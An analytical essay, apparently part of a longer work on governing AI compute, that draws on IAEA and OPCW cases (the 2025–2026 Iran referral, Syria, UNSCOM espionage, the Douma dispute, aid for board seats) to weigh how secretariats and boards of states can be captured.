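The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the eventual referral. In a statement that the UK government published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they called the duty to report mandatory and listed times when the board had not carried it out. In June 2025 the governors deferred the report to give Iran time to change course, and in September they deferred it again. In November they passed a resolution on Iran that did not include the referral. They deferred the report once more in March 2026, and in June they reaffirmed the finding but still did not report Iran. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding.

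In 2025 the governors found Iran in non-compliance within a fortnight, whereas in 2003 they had postponed the finding even though they knew the facts. This time they postponed the report to the Security Council instead. This was perhaps an improvement, since Iran and everyone else at least knew the board's position. But it was also harder to reconcile with the Statute, because most of the board's discretion ends once it has made a finding.

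During the wait, the governors voted three times on resolutions about Iran. The first vote count appears in JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025), the second in the board's own resolution, and the third in ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

| Date | Main effect | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
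| 20 November 2025 | Asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled the finding and called for full access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia, China and Niger voted against all three. One member was missing from each count. In June, Venezuela was not allowed to take part, according to the Oman Observer's *IAEA board passes resolution* (2026), and in September the missing member was a state behind on its contributions.

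The same 35 governments sat on the board throughout, because newly elected members take their seats only after the General Conference in late September. A net four of them moved from abstaining to voting in favour within ten months. The inspectors' central finding, that they could not see Iran's enriched uranium, stayed the same over that time, but those four governments became less willing to wait.

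In September, 88% of the governments that voted yes or no supported the referral. Baghaei pointed out, correctly, that about a third of the board (12 of 35) had opposed it or withheld support. All three resolutions would have passed under a chip rule requiring 18 of the 35 keys, the first with one key to spare, but would have failed under a rule requiring two-thirds, or 24. The chip would also have accepted a signature from the state in arrears unless somebody had first disabled that state's key.

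### What did the delay achieve?

Iran's cooperation worsened over the fifteen months, with one interruption. On 2 July 2025 its president signed a law suspending work with the agency. On 9 September Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume at all declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November, the day of the first vote in the table. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted the cancellation.

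That episode is the best evidence that a vote can lead to inspectors losing access, and that risk may explain some of the twelve abstentions. The evidence is still thin, because the Cairo agreement may have been failing anyway. Iran had not supplied the reports it owed under the agreement, and the agency had sent a reminder two weeks earlier.

The sponsors concluded that giving Iran more time had failed, but one of them, the United States, had badly disrupted that approach. It bombed three Iranian nuclear sites ten days after the finding. On 28 February 2026 it and Israel attacked again, two days after Grossi had attended indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. No one can tell from this whether giving Iran more time would have worked without the attacks.

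Iran's own explanation is also weak. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board that safe access to the bombed facilities was "materially impossible". In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four sponsors reply that the agency sees no current technical or safety reason to stay away from them. The damage also can't explain all the refusals. Grossi's June report lists 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities as untouched by the attacks of June 2025. Three of those are reactor units at the Bushehr power station, which inspectors visited in early June. They did not get into any of the other ten during the period the report covers. Iran also cites the continuing threat of attack, which is a better argument for keeping inspectors out of those ten, though inspectors have kept working in Ukraine during the war.

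The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attack began, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to make them. His staff had checked nearly all of it before the war, but a year later they could not say how much was left or where it was.

### The Security Council since September 2026

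The Security Council learned little from the referral, because Grossi had been sending his reports on Iran to the Council and the board at the same time since November 2025, as the restored UN resolutions required. The governors added a formal accusation, contained in the new resolution and two earlier ones, and asked him to forward all three with his latest report.

The Council met the next day and could not agree on whether its sanctions on Iran were in force. Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* reports that the sanctions committee had not met in the year since the Council revived it, because Russia and China consider it illegitimate. It had no chair and no panel of experts. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) quotes Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, as saying that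 Moscow would not allow the reimposition of sanctions "under any circumstances". Britain's ambassador told the same meeting that every member state already had a duty to enforce them.

The Security Council then met on the referral itself on 27 October. Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality of nuclear meeting at UN* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Grossi asked Iran for information and access "without any further delay". Iran's envoy, Amir Saeid Iravani, accused the Council of shielding the aggressor and criticising the victim. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, given the two vetoes.

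When the board met again on 18 November, ten weeks after the referral, inspectors could see no more than before it. They had returned only to Bushehr, in September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) summarises a confidential report by Grossi from five days before the meeting. According to the report, Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended. Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" towards the inspectors' return. Iran, China and Russia answered in a joint statement, carried in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, that the attacks had to stop and that Iran needed credible assurances they would not start again.

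### Syria on the same afternoon

On the day it reported Iran, the board closed its case against Syria, and it did so unanimously. Delegates applauded.

The case had been open since 2011, when the governors found that Syria had secretly built a reactor at Deir el-Zour and reported the matter to the Security Council. Israel had destroyed the reactor in an airstrike in 2007, and Syria had then levelled the site and never fully answered the agency's questions. Bashar al-Assad's government insisted that it had been an ordinary military building. The board therefore had to act on an inference that nobody could check for years.

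After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026) reports that excavators uncovered the remains of the reactor, and that it had been set up to produce material suitable for weapons. Syria also declared a site that the agency hadn't known about, where inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı* reports that about 55 tonnes of it were in 8,808 fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. The agency's 2011 finding was right, and if anything the agency had underestimated how much Syria was hiding.

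The Council had done nothing with the report on Syria for fifteen years, but the finding still had some use. It remained on the board's record, so a new government that wanted normal relations had a reason to clear it and a known way to do so. Four Arab states, Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, proposed the resolution that closed the matter. The sponsors of the Iran referral alluded to Syria's example as the path Iran could still take. The example is awkward because Syria took that path only after its government had been overthrown.

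### Less than a gram of plutonium

South Korea told the agency in 2004 about experiments it had never declared. In 2000 its scientists had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, part of it to around 77%. In the early 1980s others had separated less than a gram of plutonium. A bomb needs kilograms of either material. But some of the uranium was closer to weapons grade than anything in Iran's present stockpile, and the plutonium work had gone unreported for more than twenty years. The governors expressed serious concern but made no finding of noncompliance.

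Egypt's case came to the board a few months later. Egypt had failed to declare some nuclear material and some experiments in which its scientists irradiated small amounts of uranium in research reactors. It cooperated with the inquiry, and the board again made no finding.

A board applying a sensible rule consistently could have treated Iran more harshly than South Korea and Egypt. Iran had also done small plutonium experiments, but it was building an industrial enrichment plant at the same time, had hidden a whole programme, and had changed its story when inspectors found things. South Korea and Egypt had done a handful of experiments and mostly helped the agency to understand them.

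Romania is a much harder comparison. Under Nicolae Ceaușescu a Romanian laboratory had separated less than a gram of plutonium without declaring it. The government that replaced him invited the agency in and helped it to establish what had happened. In scale, in kind and in the state's willingness to cooperate, this looks very like South Korea. The governors found Romania non-compliant in 1992 and reported it to the Security Council, and twelve years later they let South Korea go. (Romania, whose own finding did it no lasting harm, was among the thirteen co-sponsors of the 2026 resolution on Iran.)

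It is hard to find a rule that explains why the board made a finding against Romania but not South Korea. Size doesn't explain it, and neither does cooperation, since Libya also cooperated and still received a finding. Carlson's test of material breach would excuse South Korea and probably Romania as well, while Goldschmidt's test of long or deliberate concealment would apply to both. The best rule I can suggest on the board's behalf is whether the government knew about the work. South Korea said that its scientists had acted without telling it, while Romania's laboratory had worked for a dictatorship. But the agency's agreements are with states, and a state must account for its nuclear material whether or not its ministers know what is in the laboratory.

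### Political judgement or selective enforcement?

A defender of the board would say that governors bring political knowledge that inspectors lack, such as whether a negotiation is close to success, what their allies will enforce, and how the accused state will react to a vote in Vienna. The timing of both Iranian cases fits this account well. In 2005 the board acted when the talks broke down, on facts it had held for almost two years. In 2025 and 2026 it again waited for diplomatic reasons, but the delay achieved less.

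Heads of the secretariat do think about politics, so the weak point of the argument is its claim that the staff lack political judgement. Grossi negotiated the Cairo agreement himself and advised at the Geneva talks, and ElBaradei chose his words in 2003 with both the American and the European positions in mind. But heads of the secretariat can't commit governments. When the board holds back a report to let diplomacy work, many of the governments that must conduct the diplomacy, or live with its failure, have taken part in the decision. A Director General who did the same alone would be risking their security on his own forecast.

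Critics say the board applies the rule only when the large powers find it convenient. The contrast between Romania and South Korea supports them. The finding against Romania harmed nobody, since the guilty government had gone and its successor wanted to break with the past. South Korea, however, had a sitting government with powerful friends. A finding would have embarrassed it and sent an American ally to the Security Council while Washington was pressing the case against Iran. That doesn't prove why the governors voted as they did. After Romania, they may simply have thought that small, old experiments didn't belong before the Security Council.

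Political judgement better explains when the board acted on Iran, while selective enforcement better explains which small cases it called non-compliance. Selective enforcement is easier to fix. If the members had agreed in advance on what counts as a serious breach, the governors could still have excused South Korea, but they would have had to say why. Carlson recommends that the agency and its members reach such a common understanding. He concedes that the lack of a definition gives the board flexibility in complicated cases, but thinks that inconsistency could damage the credibility of the whole system.

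### How far can nine decisions take the argument?

Nine decisions about eight countries are too few to estimate reliably how often the board will act in a given way. The board has never formally rejected the inspectors' facts, but that doesn't show that it never would. If the chance of rejection were 28% in every case, the board would still get through nine cases without a rejection about one time in 20. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases aren't independent. The same few governments have sat on the board for all of them, and each decision became a precedent for the next.

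The cases are also limited to matters that the staff brought to the board as serious. They leave out any problem that a Director General settled quietly with a state or put in the annual safeguards review, so they can't show whether the staff are more even-handed than the governors. South Korea and Egypt look like examples of leniency by states partly because their cases reached the board.

Most of the outcomes have several possible causes. Iran shut out inspectors after a finding, a bombing campaign and a new law, all within three weeks. Syria gave inspectors access after a finding, thirteen years of civil war and a change of government. A designer can't infer from either case how a state would respond to a finding alone.

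However, a single case is enough to show that something is possible. A board can accept that a duty is mandatory and still not carry it out for 454 days, with the states that call it mandatory taking part in the delay. It can reach opposite decisions on two very similar sets of facts without explaining the difference. It can also be right about a reactor that no longer exists, fifteen years before anyone digs up the remains.

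## How can each body be captured?

A body is captured when it bends its decisions to the interest of one state, bloc or group, against its mandate. Governors sit on a board to represent their states, so a self-interested vote counts as capture only if it also goes against the job the treaty gives the board. Staff have promised to serve no government, so any deliberate favour to one government counts.

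### What governments choose to tell inspectors

The IAEA buys commercial satellite images and takes its own samples, but it has no spies, and it often learns where to look from a government that has them. That government decides how much of what it knows to share, and when.

The United States told the agency about Syria's secret reactor only in April 2008, seven months after Israel had bombed it. Inspectors visited the site that June and found traces of processed uranium, so they did not have to rely on the American account alone, but no inspector ever saw the reactor before it was destroyed.

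Some of the agency's questions to Iran began in a similar way, with documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. When the dispute over access reached the board in June 2020, Russia's governor, Ulyanov (2020), regretted in *Statement by Russian Governor of the IAEA Board of Governors* that "Tehran and the IAEA Secretariat" had failed, as if the inspectors and the state they were inspecting shared the blame.

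Governments with good intelligence can skew which violations nuclear inspectors find by reporting only their rivals. Honest inspectors checking true tips will then mostly catch those rivals. The usual reply is that a tip only starts an inquiry, and that a uranium particle from an undeclared building is evidence whoever gave the address. That is right about any single case, but it doesn't remove the skew across cases. An AI body would have the same problem with undeclared data centres unless it kept its own count of where the chips went.

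### The relay stations in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying them. By late 1996, according to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM was systematically studying how Iraq hid things, with the help of American U-2 spy planes. It also wanted to overhear the security units that moved the evidence. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, an inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israel's Mossad to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks.

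UNSCOM's leaders knew about that eavesdropping, and it served their mandate. They apparently did not know about another operation, which Gellman (1999) described in the *Washington Post* of 2 March. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and inspectors at first collected the tapes in person. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside to intercept microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepts could help American war planners but were of no use to UNSCOM.

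Secondment, in which a government lends staff but remains their employer, made this easier. The engineer in charge told UNSCOM so little that its director of operations, a US Air Force colonel, repeatedly clashed with him until Washington recalled the colonel. The CIA informed the commission's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer, so that headquarters would not interfere, but it did not tell his superiors, Rolf Ekeus of Sweden and then Richard Butler of Australia. American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms control, but thought discovery unlikely enough to go ahead.

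The story rests on anonymous US officials and on documents they described. Ekeus did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and would have noticed anything odd. Press reports that January had also conflicted. According to Vest and Madsen (1999), the *New York Times* reported one CIA spy, *Time* reported several military intelligence agents, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported a National Security Agency device. But Washington had confirmed the eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about, and when asked about the hidden antennas, its spokesmen declined to repeat their earlier flat denials. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, unlike many accounts, distinguishes the eavesdropping UNSCOM knew about from the operation using hidden antennas. The hidden antenna operation is likely but unproven.

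James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, replied that Iraq was a unique case, since other states accept arms inspectors voluntarily. Ekeus could point to a better defence, that a head who knows about the problem can act on it, as he did in 1991 when he found American team leaders reporting straight to Washington and stopped them. But UNSCOM's reputation was already damaged by January 1999, before the relay stations were public. Gellman (1999) had reported that Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, found the evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence convincing. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, noted that Annan's spokesman then softened the previous day's denial. Diplomats told her that the inspection system might not survive. UNSCOM's inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and they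 never went back.

The technicians took over UNSCOM's equipment and access, but nothing in this story shows that they changed its findings. For an AI body, that kind of takeover may be a larger danger than altered findings. Such a body would install tamper-resistant hardware in other countries' data centres, and only a few companies and governments have people who can design it. Those data centres hold trained models and trade secrets worth far more to a rival than Iraqi radio traffic was. Chinese officials who had read about the relay stations would want to know who employed the engineers, and American officials would too if the engineers came from China.

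### Choosing whom to inspect hardest

Staff also have power over where they look. For decades the IAEA applied much the same checklist to every reactor and store, so states with large civilian nuclear industries got most of the inspections. Under the state-level concept, staff instead consider a country as a whole. They use any relevant information they have to work out the quickest ways it could get material for a bomb, and concentrate on those. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but it also lets the secretariat decide which governments deserve more suspicion.

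Russian diplomats led the objections from 2012, complaining that staff had gone ahead without the board's approval and that Western intelligence could end up steering inspections. In *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, Hibbs (2012) correctly doubted that the quarrel would end by the following summer. In September 2013 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the board a report explaining the state-level concept. Rockwood, who had been the agency's senior safeguards lawyer, recalls in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that members gave it "a decidedly vitriolic response". Some also attacked older measures. After a year of consultations Amano sent a longer explanation, in which the IAEA (2014) stressed that staff were working within the agency's existing legal powers.

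Inspectors were worried because Iraq had passed its inspections at declared sites before 1991 while building a secret programme elsewhere. A uniform checklist is fair and easy to audit, but a state that wants to cheat can use it to plan around inspections. The objectors argued more about what staff might do with their discretion than about anything they had done with it. Russia also had its own interests. It faces few inspections as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, and it was helping Iran run a reactor. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, treats Russia's new assertiveness as a matter of national policy. So a state's complaint that staff have been captured can itself be an attempt to weaken them.

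The objection was still fair. A state that controls what inspectors hear has some control over whom they inspect, and nobody outside the secretariat can easily check how staff weighed the information. The board could approve the list of relevant factors in advance, and staff could record which factor led to each extra inspection. Inspectors would keep their discretion, but an auditor could later compare how they had treated two similar countries.

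### Two inspectors and the Douma report

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the ban on chemical weapons and, like the IAEA, has both a professional secretariat and a council of states. On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine gas. Two people who had worked on the inquiry disagreed.

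One, Ian Henderson, had examined two gas cylinders found in the town. He thought somebody had more likely put them there by hand than dropped them from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. His assessment appeared on an activist website in May 2019. The other, the chemist Brendan Whelan, had written most of the team's first draft. Whelan (2026) says the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also omitted the finding that certain chlorine compounds in the samples were no more concentrated than in nature.

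The OPCW answered in its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) that Henderson and Whelan had seen only part of the evidence. Henderson had supported the team but was not a member. Whelan had stayed at the command post in Damascus because he lacked the training for field work, had agreed to the interim report in writing, and had left before the team did most of its analysis. Three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy had since modelled the cylinders by computer. The inquiry also found that Henderson had recruited university professors against orders and given them a memory stick with highly protected files. It could not show that either man had leaked the assessment.

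This reply is rather lopsided, covering at length who had the right to see which file without mentioning the toxicologists. The organisation also erred in its treatment of Whelan. He appealed to the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff cases against international bodies, and it awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had first asked for. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), which is hostile to the dissenters, points out that the judges ruled on disciplinary procedure, not on Douma. That is a fair correction to Whelan's supporters, who have called him vindicated.

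Whelan quotes an email in which the Director-General's chief of cabinet told two scientists not to "engage with this person". He writes that the same official had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the United States in bombing Syria in response to the alleged chemical attack in Douma. If Whelan's account is accurate, putting a man with that history between a critic and the head of the organisation was a bad mistake, whatever happened in Douma.

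The evidence about the attack itself favours the OPCW. A second team of its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 people identified by name (OPCW 2023). According to Daily Sabah, the team tested and rejected the claim that the scene was staged. The team belonged to the same secretariat, so its check was not fully independent. However, Arms Control Today's *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings* reports that outside reviewers who read the leaked papers also thought the original conclusion was sound. Russia, Syria's ally, promoted the dissent at the UN. In the week after the attack, four Russian intelligence officers had been caught outside the OPCW's headquarters trying to break into its wireless network.

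When managers overrule a dissenting minority, outsiders have trouble telling whether the dissent was weak or the managers were captured and buried a good one, because the file is confidential either way. If staff were judging an AI company's safety tests, a treaty could let any member of the evaluation team attach a signed dissent to the report that goes to the board. The board might misuse some dissents, as Russia did with Henderson's, but inspectors would have less reason to leak.

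Governments can also put cruder pressure on staff by withholding an agency's funding, sanctioning its officials, or removing its head, as the OPCW's members did to José Bustani in 2002 at American insistence.

### Contradicting Washington in 2003

The IAEA's work in Iraq before the American invasion is the best evidence that staff can resist such pressure. The US government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and that it had tried to buy uranium from Niger and ordered aluminium tubes for enrichment centrifuges. In February 2003 the US gave the agency copies of the documents about Niger, and inspectors compared them with genuine papers from the same offices.

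On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The tubes, as far as inspectors could tell, were for rockets. After three months of intrusive inspections his staff had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its programme. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began a few days later, and the American team that then searched the country concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. (Its final report came out under Charles Duelfer, formerly UNSCOM's deputy head.)

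The agency had every weakness found in the earlier cases. It depended on American intelligence and money, and it employed many Americans. It got the answer right because inspectors could visit the sites and test the documents themselves, and because ElBaradei was willing to state the findings in public. But the findings did not prevent the war. A Director General in ElBaradei's position who held a compute key could have acted on his conclusion, and the US government would have had a much stronger reason to get control of him beforehand.

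### When governors vote together

Findlay (2012) reviewed the IAEA in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, and the people he consulted thought highly of the secretariat's competence. On the board of governors, however, the "spirit of Vienna", the old habit of deciding by consensus, had weakened as rich and developing countries divided over compliance and verification. On Iran, for example, the board acted unanimously at first but has had to vote since September 2005.

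Voting in blocs can let a few governments control many seats. Suppose 18 of the 35 governors agree to decide their position in private by majority vote and then vote together. Ten governments, a majority of the 18, would then control the board. If those ten had a similar arrangement among themselves, six would be enough.

No group on the board is that disciplined. In all three recent votes on Iran, only Niger joined Russia and China in voting no, and the other developing countries split between support and abstention. The great powers influence the board more loosely, because other governments adjust to what they expect the great powers to do. Hibbs (2020) predicted that relations between Washington and Moscow would largely determine how far the agency could press Iran.

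Blocs also have legitimate uses. A small state can resist a large one more easily with allies, and 35 governments could hardly negotiate if each spoke only for itself. States that vote alike may also just agree. Voting records can't show which of these explanations is right, so researchers have turned to evidence about money.

### What is a seat worth?

Governments don't publish what they pay for votes, so researchers look for aid that rises when a state gains a seat and falls when it leaves. The Security Council suits this method because ten of its members serve fixed two-year terms. Kuziemko and Werker, in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), compared the aid countries received in years on the Council with the aid they received in other years. American aid to a country rose by 59% while it served, and UN aid by 8%. The increase was larger in years of major diplomatic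 crises, when a vote was worth more. Countries' need for aid doesn't follow this pattern, so it is unlikely to explain the increase.

In *Who Gets What from International Organizations*, Getmansky (2017) examined whether member states of the IAEA got more technical aid after serving on its board. This aid pays for things such as cancer treatment equipment and training for reactor staff. Her data cover 157 member states from 2004 to 2012, with 1,313 observations, each of one country in one year. She also measured each state's political distance from the United States by its votes in the UN General Assembly, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for the most distant.

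Overall, board members were no more likely than other states to get aid. A seat raised the chance of aid only among states politically distant from the United States, by about 10 percentage points for those at a distance of 0.75 or more. Getmansky interprets this increase as aid given to win over governments that would otherwise be uncooperative. For states very close to the United States, a seat lowered the chance by about 70 points, but that figure probably reflects rich allies that sit on the board and never apply.

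She also looked at how much each recipient got. A designated member at 0.75, roughly South Africa's position, received 77% more than a similar state without a designated seat, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 21% to 159%. She found no significant effect for Argentina, at about 0.6, or for elected members at any distance. Syria, for example, received around $500,000 a year before and during its 2005–2006 term, then $1.3 million and $838,000 in the two years after, from projects approved while it was on the board.

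These results are suggestive at best. The link between a seat and the chance of aid depends on a statistical interaction that is significant only at the 10% level. The 77% must come from very few countries, since the board has only 13 designated members and most of them are donors or allies of Washington. Elected members make up 22% of the observations and designated members 9%, yet the board as a whole makes up 24%, so the coding seems to have counted some states in both groups. Above all, Getmansky measured aid, not votes. A state may get more money without selling a vote on Iran, either because its diplomats spend two years in Vienna learning how to write a good application or because the board gives final approval to the projects and its members favor their own countries.

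The sums are also small. The median allocation was about $347,000 a year, so a 77% increase would add about $270,000. A government that wanted to start or stop a large training run could afford to offer far more, and it could pay in chips or cloud access instead of cash.

Money also flows the other way, from states that want a Security Council seat to the states that elect them. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that larger donors are more likely to win election to the Council. Anyiam Osigwe (2025) studied Nigeria, which runs a loan fund at the African Development Bank and needs West African votes for its Council campaigns. West African states got preferential access to the fund during Nigeria's term on the Council. The paper is a draft, and her interviews suggest that Nigeria rarely uses the fund this way, but it offers some evidence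 that states other than the United States also use money for influence.

### Governors with a stake in the case

In February 2006, when the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, Syria voted no while secretly building a reactor of its own. Nobody else on the board knew about the reactor, and Syria's vote didn't change the result, but a state hiding its own nuclear work was helping to judge Iran's concealment.

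The IAEA's Statute does not require a governor to step aside when the board is judging the governor's own state. The UN Charter does require a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, though not from votes on sanctions or force. Neither document requires a state's allies to abstain, and allies are the more common problem. Russia and China voted against reporting Iran, and the board that chose not to report South Korea in 2004 included its ally, the United States.

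Barring states from voting whenever they have a stake in the decision would not work for AI. The United States and China have a stake in almost every large training run, and neither would accept the decisions of a board that excluded them both. A narrower ban is more practical. A state could speak but not vote when the board was judging that state's conduct or the conduct of a company based there. If each governor held a key, the chips would also need a way to ignore that state's key for the decision, and whoever decided when to ignore it would become worth capturing too.

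### Seats that never come up for election

The board's 13 designated members are in practice nearly the same states every year. A majority of the full board is 18 votes, so if the designated members agree, they need only five of the 22 elected members, while the elected members need 18 of their 22 to act without them. Mayhew shows that some delegates at the 1956 talks already called such places "permanent seats".

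The advantage grows with time. A designated member's diplomats know the files and the people, and remember what a colleague's government promised six years ago. Most elected governors leave just as they are beginning to learn how the board works. A favour for a designated member keeps its value for decades, while a favour for an elected member has to be repeated for its successor. This might be why Getmansky found larger amounts of aid only among designated members, though her data are too limited to tell.

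The designated members include the United States, Russia, China and India, which seldom agree on anything important, so it is hard for any one power to capture the group. The greater risk is that the members protect their shared interests, starting with their own seats.

### Is the Iran case political?

Iran has accused both the staff and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of being captured. Two days before the board voted in September 2026 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, Iran's mission in Vienna criticized the staff's work, telling the agency to stop "politically influenced reporting". AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reports that after the vote Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool". The Arms Control Association quotes a joint statement in which Iran, Russia and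 China said the decision had no legal basis and risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that the board was enforcing a legal duty and relying on professional evidence. Their statement introducing the November 2025 resolution, published by the UK government, praised the inspectors' independence and said they were asking for "no more than what Iran is already legally obliged to provide". The American ambassador said after the referral that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

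The sponsors have the better case on the main fact, even for readers who distrust the inspectors, because Iran agrees that it has not let them into the bombed sites. Iran disputes only whether it has a good excuse. Its two complaints are also hard to reconcile. If the staff's reports are politically biased, leaving the matter to technical experts would not remove the bias. A decision not to report Iran would have been just as political, but in Iran's favour.

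The sponsors' account is weaker on timing and motive. They had accepted the fifteen-month delay, and one of them had bombed Iran during it. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told AFP that some governments saw the referral as a way to add legal pressure to economic strangulation and a naval blockade. So the case was sound, but an interested party brought it at a time that suited its own aims. A stricter recusal rule might have barred the United States from voting, but the resolution would still have passed, by 22 to 3.

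### How many have to be won over?

Secret work inside a secretariat can begin with very few people. The operation in Iraq needed an engineer, at least two other technicians, and a deputy head who did not interfere. Falsifying a finding is harder, because samples pass through several laboratories and many inspectors see the results. Misusing a compute key is more like the Iraq operation, because an attacker needs only the people who sign. That could be the Director General alone, or three of five senior officials if the treaty requires three signatures.

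A board looks much safer by this count, but how much safer depends on the voting rule. The next table shows how many supporters an opponent would have had to win over to defeat each of the board's three recent resolutions on Iran. Under the IAEA's rule those supporters would have had to vote no, but abstaining would have been enough under a chip rule requiring 18 of the 35 keys.

| Resolution | Votes for and against | Supporters who must switch to no, IAEA rule | Supporters who must stay out, 18-key rule |
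|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 19–3 | 8 | 2 |
| June 2026 | 21–3 | 9 | 4 |
| September 2026 | 23–3 | 10 | 6 |

It is also much easier to persuade a government to stay out of a quarrel than to change sides in public. The key rule therefore makes it easier to block the board, while anyone who wants to force a decision through still needs all 18. This is useful for stopping a dangerous run if the chips run nothing without a signature, but it is a weakness when the aim is to switch off a cheat whose licence renews by default. A second key held by the other body would change these numbers again.

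A board's capture is easier to see, at least in part. Everyone in Vienna knows within hours how each governor voted, and allies, journalists and domestic opponents can ask why. Any payment for the vote stays hidden, and may show up only as an average in decades of aid data. In a secretariat, even what captured staff do can stay hidden. The relay stations went up in 1996, and the public didn't hear about their antennas until 1999. In between, several people learned part of the truth, but none worked for anyone who wanted to publish it. According to Gellman, some of UNSCOM's technicians noticed strange radio bursts, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed that Americans were behind them. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and asked Washington for an explanation but didn't get one.

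Once exposed, capture is easier to repair among staff than on a board. A Director General can dismiss an official, and an auditor can reopen that official's cases. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, so that no government could recall them, but inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002. A board can't dismiss a member state for taking a bribe. Elected members leave after two years, but designated members stay, and governments have been trying since 1999 to bring even a modest enlargement of the board into force.

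Neither kind of repair can undo a signature that a chip has already accepted. If captured officials or governors wrongly refuse a training run, their successors can approve it the next year, though the company will have lost time and money. But a wrongly approved run produces a model, and copies of it may be on machines that no key controls.

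## What happens when the board does not act?

A board's treaty determines what happens when the board does not act, and at the IAEA nothing happens. A report cannot go to the Security Council without a vote, so the governors could hold back their report on Iran for 454 days without anyone voting for the delay. If the Statute had instead sent every non-compliance finding to the Council after 30 days unless a majority of the board objected, 18 governments would have had to vote openly to keep the report in Vienna. The governors might have found those votes in June 2025, when talks still seemed possible, but probably not at five meetings in a row.

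The default is what happens if the board does not act. It can matter as much as the division of work between staff and states, because governments often prefer not to take sides. In November 2025, twelve of the 35 governors on the IAEA's board abstained in a vote on Iran. Depending on the rule, those abstentions could have counted as support, opposition or nothing.

### Stopping an inspection and starting one

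Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. It sends the request simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a board of 41 states. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and the staff start preparing at once. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 states. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council is divided, or too few delegates can contact their capitals in time, the inspection goes ahead.

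Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes, however many members take part, so a government that abstains or misses the meeting makes the inspection more likely to go ahead. If eleven members don't vote, the Council cannot stop it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, only nine others need to hold back their votes.

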